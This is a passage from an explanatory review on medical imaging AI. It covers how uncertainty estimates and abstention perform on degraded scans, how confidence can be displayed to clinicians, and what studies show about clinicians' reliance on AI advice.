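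Poor images also raise *q*. Suppose the software has an 8% chance of missing a clot on the woman's smeared scan, and the radiologist has a 5% chance on the same images. A repeat scan costs as much as three reviews but lowers the chance of a miss to 1%. If a miss costs as much as 100 reviews, the expected costs in units of one review are 8 for accepting the software's answer, 1 + 5 = 6 for the radiologist's review and 3 + 1 = 4 for the repeat scan. A system that can only pass the same images to a person cannot request the repeat scan, which has the lowest expected cost.

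The rule also depends on *p* being accurate for the scan in question. If the software puts the chance of error at 1% for a poor scan because it was calibrated on a mixture of good and poor images, it will answer.

### Sixty simulated patients

In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal (2026) tested whether uncertainty estimates could be used to detect failures on degraded images. They simulated brain MRIs of 60 people and trained networks to outline tumours using images from 42 of those people. They applied eight kinds of degradation to images from the ten test subjects. To estimate uncertainty, they ran each image slice through a network 30 times with dropout and averaged the entropy over the whole slice. They counted a slice as a failure if its Dice score, which measures overlap with the true outline, was below 0.65.

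The table shows the results for their better network on 120 slices at the middle of five severity levels. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failed slice had higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen successful one.

| Degradation | Average Dice | AUC for spotting failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.982 | No failures |
| Contrast shift | 0.205 | 0.992 |
| Noise | 0.911 | 0.843 |
| Missing patches | 0.793 | 0.293 |
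| Motion blur | 0.948 | 0.252 |
| Low resolution | 0.932 | 0.160 |
| Defocus blur | 0.948 | 0.109 |

Brightness shifts and JPEG compression caused no failures. The abstract's conclusion that uncertainty rises with degradation and tracks error holds for only the first two kinds of damage. In the last four rows the AUC is well below 0.5, so the failed slices tended to have lower uncertainty than the good ones. A system that referred the most uncertain slices for review would have missed many of the failures.

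Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal point out that the milder degradations produced too few failures for a reliable AUC. But they treat missing patches as a real weakness because failures did occur there. Averaging uncertainty across each slice may explain this weakness. Uncertainty was highest at the tumour's edge, so if a patch hides the tumour and the network outlines nothing, there is no edge and the whole slice scores as certain. Small tumours, which are easy to get wrong, would also add little to the average.

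The study tested abstention only on clean images, where withholding an answer on a quarter of the slices raised the Dice score from 0.990 to 0.994. No slice had failed, so abstaining could barely improve the score. Real anatomy is also far more varied than simulated anatomy.

### Tests on real patients

Shet and colleagues added noise, blur, uneven brightness and contrast changes to brain MRIs from 271 patients. Under severe uneven brightness, a single network's uncertainty rose by only about 5%, while its calibration error rose by about 25%, from 0.077 to 0.096. Disagreement among three networks rose by 23% under the same condition and by 31% under severe blur.

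This favours ensembles, but less than the percentages suggest. Shet and colleagues measured disagreement as a variance, which is a squared quantity, so a 23% rise means the typical gap between networks grew by about 11%. The damage was also mild, lowering the single network's average Dice score from 0.900 to 0.882 at worst. A rise in average disagreement also doesn't show that disagreement identifies the patients whose outlines went wrong.

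Dropout can miss errors without any damage to the image. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence is Not Reliability*, ran two networks 20 times each on brain MRIs of 126 patients. In both, wrongly labelled points had higher uncertainty than correct ones about 97% of the time. But one network was almost never uncertain about the enhancing tumour, the part that lights up with contrast dye, even though its average Dice score there was only 0.714. Patients with badly wrong outlines of this part looked as certain as patients with good ones. The 97% gave no hint of this. (Wong and colleagues also report an extreme calibration error of 0.915 for this part. It may be inflated, because among points with a predicted probability below 10% they counted only those that really were tumour.)

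Sadib and colleagues tested a complete abstention policy. Their five networks sorted thyroid ultrasound images into "biopsy", "no biopsy" and "radiologist review". They then applied the policy unchanged to images from another source.

| | Original source (5,000 images) | Outside source (614 images) |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for cancer | 0.938 | 0.787 |
| Calibration error | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Sent for review | 31.1% | 63.0% |
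| Biopsy recommendations that were right | 95.1% | 62.4% |

The networks disagreed more on the unfamiliar images and abstained far more often, as they should. A stricter version, which the researchers had chosen in advance for the outside test, sent 83.7% for review. This protects patients but saves little work. The answers it did give were also worse. Fewer of the outside images showed cancer, which makes a "biopsy" answer less likely to be right, but that alone would have lowered the share of "biopsy" answers that were right only to about 83%. Abstention therefore prevented only some of the errors on unfamiliar images.

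On the original images, the networks' ordinary confidence ranked errors better than their disagreement did. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the risk was 3.1% with confidence and 4.5% with disagreement. Disagreement can miss errors because networks that all assign cancer a 55% probability agree with each other but are still likely to be wrong.

The most encouraging result comes from breast screening. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past mammograms. The researchers set thresholds on half of them and tested on the rest. The strategy used the AI's reading alone when its estimated uncertainty was low, which happened in 38% of exams, and two radiologists read the others. It would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, and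 recalled about as many women. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the low-uncertainty exams and 0.87 on the rest.

Young women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain score. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram, so the score seems to reflect some of the uncertainty in the input. But both halves of the data came from the same Dutch programme, and results at a clinic elsewhere could be closer to the thyroid result. *Self-supervised 3D deep learning on preoperative contrast-enhanced computed tomography* reports a smaller gain, but in an outside group of patients. Its program predicts how far oesophageal cancer has spread, and its AUC in that group rose from 0.860 to about 0.905 when it withheld an answer on the 30% of cases with the most uncertain predictions.

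None of these studies checked whether abstention picks out scans that were poor to begin with. Shet and colleagues came closest, with artificial damage.

### Confident language models

A language model can state its confidence in words, such as "95% sure", but it produces this phrase as it does the rest of its answer, by choosing likely words. Unless training has tied the number to accuracy, the number may reflect how confident such answers usually sound. If a model has just described clear lungs on an X-ray it never received, nothing in that description makes a low number likely to follow.

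Developers can instead ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. But the answers can still agree when the image is poor, because the question stays the same. In the example of the broken rib and collarbone, an ideal model would give the same answer about nine times in ten with a sharp X-ray or with none, so a rule that accepts nine out of ten would accept both. The 90% without an X-ray may even be well calibrated over all such questions, but it isn't based on this patient's bones. Internal signals like those that predicted when MedGemma would abstain don't help either if the model hasn't responded to the defect.

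A more informative check is to change the image, for example by replacing it with a blank one, and ask the question again. If the model gives the same answer just as often, the image contributed little. The answer may still be right, since a patient's history can sometimes settle a diagnosis, but a radiologist should review any radiology report that would have been the same without the scan.

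## Showing input uncertainty to clinicians

An uncertainty estimate helps the breathless woman only if her doctor sees it in a form they can act on. The table uses invented numbers to show seven ways of displaying uncertainty about her scan.

| Display | Example | What her doctor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Quality warning with its reason | "Movement blurs the lower lobes" | Look at that region herself, or repeat the scan |
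| Probability or interval | "Embolism, 8%" or "nodule, 6.6–8.6 mm" | Compare it with the level at which she would test or treat |
| Set of possible diagnoses | "Embolism or no embolism" | Look for other evidence, because the software hasn't excluded a clot |
| Map of doubtful regions | Colour over the smeared arteries | Check those places first |
| Marks on filled-in content | A line where the measured anatomy ends | Ignore any finding beyond the line |
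| Links to sources | A link from each sentence to the image or note behind it | Compare the sentence with the original |
| Withheld answer | "Cannot assess, please repeat" | Order the repeat before deciding |

### What one confidence figure leaves out

A single percentage doesn't show where the doubt comes from. Suppose the software reports "no embolism, 70%" for three patients:

- The breathless woman's scan is smeared, so a repeat might settle the question.
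- A man with one lung has a sharp scan, but the training data contained hardly anyone like him. A repeat would look the same, so a radiologist should read the scan instead.
- Another woman has a sharp scan and ordinary anatomy, but a band in one artery fits both a new clot and the scar of an old one. Her doctor needs other evidence, such as an earlier scan.

A confidence score of 70% doesn't show clinicians whether the doubt comes from the image, the model or the disease. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* warns that colour maps of confidence cause the same confusion, because clinicians can mistake gaps in a model's training for a medically difficult case.

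Clinicians seem to want different displays for different kinds of uncertainty. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US prescribers about software that passes a case to them. When the medical evidence didn't favour one treatment, 71.0% wanted to see the competing options and 15.3% wanted the clinical data without a recommendation. When the software had data on too few similar cases, 36.9% wanted the options and 46.9% wanted the clinical data without a recommendation. Most respondents came from one university hospital system, and the survey measured their preferences, not whether they would make better decisions.

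*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) describes a small test in which five medical experts classified blood cells and saw the reasons for the model's uncertainty. Their confidence tended to rise when the model was right and sure, and to fall when it was wrong and unsure. The effect was mixed when the model was wrong but sure, which is when a doctor most needs help.

### Probabilities on the screen

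Doctors with different thresholds can all use a probability. However, showing one can also make people more cautious about all advice, including correct advice.

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) is a randomised trial in which 30 US pharmacists compared photographs of dispensed pills with a reference image. Each checked 100 prescriptions with software advice and 100 without. The advice showed half the pharmacists only whether features such as colour and shape matched, while the other half also saw a chart of the software's probabilities. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the right decision.

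| Software's advice | No advice shown | Advice only | Advice with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: reject a wrong drug | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Right: accept a correct drug | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrong: accept a wrong drug | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Wrong: reject a correct drug | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Overall, pharmacists were right in 93.1% of checks with the probabilities, 94.2% with advice alone and 91.3% without help. Lester and colleagues conclude that the probabilities protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong drug. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the comparison is 25 versus 23 right decisions out of 30.

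The evidence for increased caution is stronger. When the software correctly advised accepting a drug, pharmacists who saw the probabilities rejected it 5.9% of the time, compared with 0.8% for those who saw only the advice. Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 prescriptions, 1.5% of them wrongly, and the software is nearly always right. If pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial, showing them the probabilities would lead to about 500 more unnecessary double-checks and catch about 6 more wrong drugs. That could still be worthwhile, since a double-check takes little time and a wrong drug can be fatal.

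Pharmacists who saw the probabilities were 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster per check, depending on the type of case, though they were also about seven years younger on average. The researchers excluded blurry photographs, so the trial doesn't show how pharmacists would respond to a poor image.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) describes a breast ultrasound experiment in which 28 clinicians took longer when the software was less confident. They also trusted its advice less and agreed with it less when its confidence was below 90%. This looks like sensible caution, though images that are hard for software may be hard for people too, and all participants saw the displays in the same order. The paper reports that high confidence reduced accuracy, but its table marks that 1.5-percentage-point drop as statistically significant and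 an 8.7-point drop at low confidence as not significant. This is odd, so the accuracy result needs confirmation.

A doctor also has to combine the software's probability with her own reading. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

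Treating the radiologist's and the software's estimates as independent is especially risky on a poor scan. Suppose 10% of patients like the breathless woman have an embolism. Her radiologist sees the smear and estimates 30%, and the software also gives 30%. If the two estimates were independent, together they would raise the chance to 62%, but if both come from the same smear, the chance is still about 30%. A display could reduce this error by listing the images and facts behind the software's figure.

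Expressing uncertainty in vague words may be worse than giving a number. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites research, not specific to clinicians, in which hedged answers made people less likely to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate. By contrast, *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) describes critical-care clinicians who responded to moderate risk scores by prioritizing gathering more information. A display of input uncertainty should have this effect, because clinicians often need more information when a scan is poor.

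A trial listed on the University of California, San Francisco website tests whether 95% intervals improve diagnosis in patients with chest pain or breathlessness and help clinicians recover from deliberately misleading predictions.

### Sets, maps and filled-in anatomy

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) reports experiments with 600 paid participants in which showing people a model's set of possible answers made them more accurate than giving them no help or a list of fixed length, but not consistently faster. When the model did badly on one group of cases, the sets could also make people less accurate on that group, and poor scans might well be such a group.

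*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that theory doesn't fully determine how a person should best use a prediction set. A doctor shown "embolism or no embolism" still has to decide what to do, and the set could mean a 3% chance of a clot or a 60% chance, which call for different treatment.

Uncertainty maps show clinicians where to look for errors in software's output. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation* (2025), radiation oncologists corrected software outlines for prostate cancer first without an uncertainty map and then with one. With the map, median correction time fell by 14–33% for three of them and stayed at an estimated 7 minutes for a fourth. Practice may explain some of the time saved, since the map always came second. The oncologists also worried that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to make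 necessary corrections outside the map's coloured area.

That concern is justified if a defect hides a lesion completely. If a network misses a hidden tumour, as in the simulated brain scans described earlier, it draws no boundary there. An uncertainty map would therefore leave the region blank, just like healthy tissue.

*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports 270 evaluations by nine physicians. With uncertainty information, their average trust in the outlines rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. These results don't prove that an uncertainty map is safe, because they could look the same if the physicians had stopped checking areas without colour.

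Marks that separate measured from filled-in content work best when the boundary between them is clear. If software extends a CT scan beyond the scanner's field of view, it can draw a line at the edge of the field. An accelerated MRI has no such boundary, because every pixel depends on both measurements and learned assumptions. The closest substitute is a map showing how much each area varies across the plausible images that fit the data.

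### Links that persuade too well

Links from an AI's statements to their sources let doctors check those statements instead of relying on a confidence percentage. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 dermatology physicians and 736 decisions. The physicians answered a question, saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

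The table shows their behaviour when only one of the two, physician or model, was right at first.

| Situation | Physician found a supporting source | Physician found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: physician adopted its answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Model wrong: physician kept her own answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Source support was useful evidence that an answer was correct, because the model was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found support and 65.8% of the others. But when physicians thought a source supported a wrong answer, they usually gave up their own correct one. The experiment didn't randomise support, so physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more inclined to think its sources supported it.

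Links need to lead to the original input. In the earlier example of the invented aspirin allergy, a link to the recording would let a doctor find that the patient's answer was inaudible. A link from a later summary to yesterday's signed note would show only the same false entry and make it look confirmed. For the woman's scan, the link should open the image as it was before any AI enhancement.

### Warning only when the decision could change

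If 35% of chest scans are poor, as in the Boston study, a warning on every poor scan would soon become routine. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) notes that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or fits badly into their work, and may instead treat outputs as simply correct or incorrect.

A warning rule that misses some cases can still help more patients if doctors act on its warnings more often. In an invented example, 350 of 1,000 scans are poor, but only 40 of those need a different decision. If every poor scan has a warning and doctors act on 30% of the warnings, they correct 12 decisions. If a stricter rule produces 70 warnings, covers 35 of the 40 cases and leads doctors to act on 80% of its warnings, they correct 28.

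One such rule is to warn only if the plausible results fall on both sides of a treatment threshold. If nodules of 8 mm or larger need a follow-up scan, this rule calls for a warning about a blurred nodule measured at 7.6 mm, give or take 1 mm, but not about a 4 mm nodule with the same uncertainty, even though the scan is just as poor.

Some evidence supports showing AI advice selectively. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* compared several ways of combining radiologists' and AI opinions. The AUC was 0.830 for radiologists alone, 0.840 with AI assistance in every case, and 0.843 when the AI's opinion counted only in uncertain cases. The 0.003 gain from selective use is tiny, but it suggests that giving radiologists less AI advice need not reduce accuracy.

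Warnings can also work, as they did in the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. But each doctor had only six cases, too few to grow tired of warnings.

The strongest warning a system can give is to withhold its recommendation. *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system* tested software that helps decide whether patients with a disease of the central retina need an injection. The researchers considered a policy of giving no recommendation when the estimated probability of an injection was between 20% and 80%. The policy would have withheld recommendations for 89 of 412 examinations, including 36 of the 61 that the software got wrong. The software was wrong in 40% of those 89 examinations and 8% of the rest.

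The policy detects only borderline scores, so it can't replace a check on image quality. A system that withholds answers too readily can also delay care that the evidence supports, as *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice* points out.

### The woman's report, rewritten

Human readers already hedge more when an image is poor. *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of written reasoning about chest X-rays, found expressions such as "cannot exclude" in 84.1% of readings of suboptimal images and 44.2% of readings of good ones. Because hedging is common even for good images, it is only a weak sign of a poor one. Suboptimal images accounted for about 41% of all readings and 57% of those with a hedge.

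A useful report has to be more specific. The woman's original report reads "No pulmonary embolism. Nodule, 7.6 mm." It could instead read:

> The patient breathed out and moved during the scan. There is no clot in the main or lobar arteries. Movement blurs the smaller arteries in both lower lobes, so this scan cannot exclude a clot there. She should have a repeat angiogram before an embolism is ruled out. If she cannot hold her breath, the radiologist can advise on a faster scan or another test. The nodule measures 7.6 mm, but movement makes this uncertain by about 1 mm, so it should be measured again on the repeat scan.

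This version names the defect, the findings it affects and the next step. It also keeps the finding that the scan does support, the absence of a large clot, because the doctor can use it immediately. It gives no probability of embolism, because a figure calibrated mostly on good scans would be misleading here.

Any program that reads the report needs the same information in a form it can process, such as an entry that marks the lower-lobe arteries as "not assessable" because of movement.

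Software can learn to recognise when a case contains too little information. Sui, Rosen and colleagues (2026) write in *The value of doubt* that ConfiDx, a language model trained to do this, helps physicians recognise and explain uncertainty. For images, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* suggests a quality indicator that could include how fast the endoscope moves and how long the doctor inspects an area. The researchers didn't test one, but the idea is attractive because a doctor could respond by slowing down during the examination.

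### What a sound test has to measure

Average accuracy can hide harm, as the 23 abandoned answers in the dermatology experiment show. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two measures:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the clinician switched to the AI's answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{cases where the clinician kept her answer}}{\text{cases where she was right and the AI was wrong}}$$

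Ideally, both would be 100%. In Chanda and colleagues' study, they were 64.3% and 64.6%. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists scored 10.0% on the first measure, ignoring nearly all the advice that could have helped them, and 85.6% on the second.

A good display should make clinicians reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more right ones. In the pooled results, the pharmacists rejected 86% of wrong recommendations when shown probabilities, instead of 81%, but they also rejected 5.4% of right ones, instead of 2.8%.

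Researchers need many wrong outputs to measure such changes. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between 76.7% and 83.3%, they need about 570 decisions in each group, and more if each person makes several. The pharmacist trial had 30. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) had more. When readers disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer in 39.2% of 240 assessments where it was right and 30.2% of 189 where it was wrong. That difference could still be due to chance after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons.

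Researchers often add errors to an AI's output on purpose so that they have enough to study. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment with six radiologists in which 30% of the AI's mammogram ratings were off by one category. The radiologists didn't know this, and their reading sessions were at least a month apart. These precautions make the comparison fairer, but radiologists may become more suspicious of software that is wrong so often than they would be of a real product.

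Testing a display of input uncertainty also needs the mix of clean, visibly poor and cleaned-up scans proposed earlier, with both right and wrong AI outputs for each kind. Some warnings should be mistaken, because some real ones will be. Researchers should record how long each decision takes, which repeat scans clinicians order and any disease those scans reveal. The test should run for months of ordinary work, since clinicians who respond to a warning in the first week may ignore it by the tenth.
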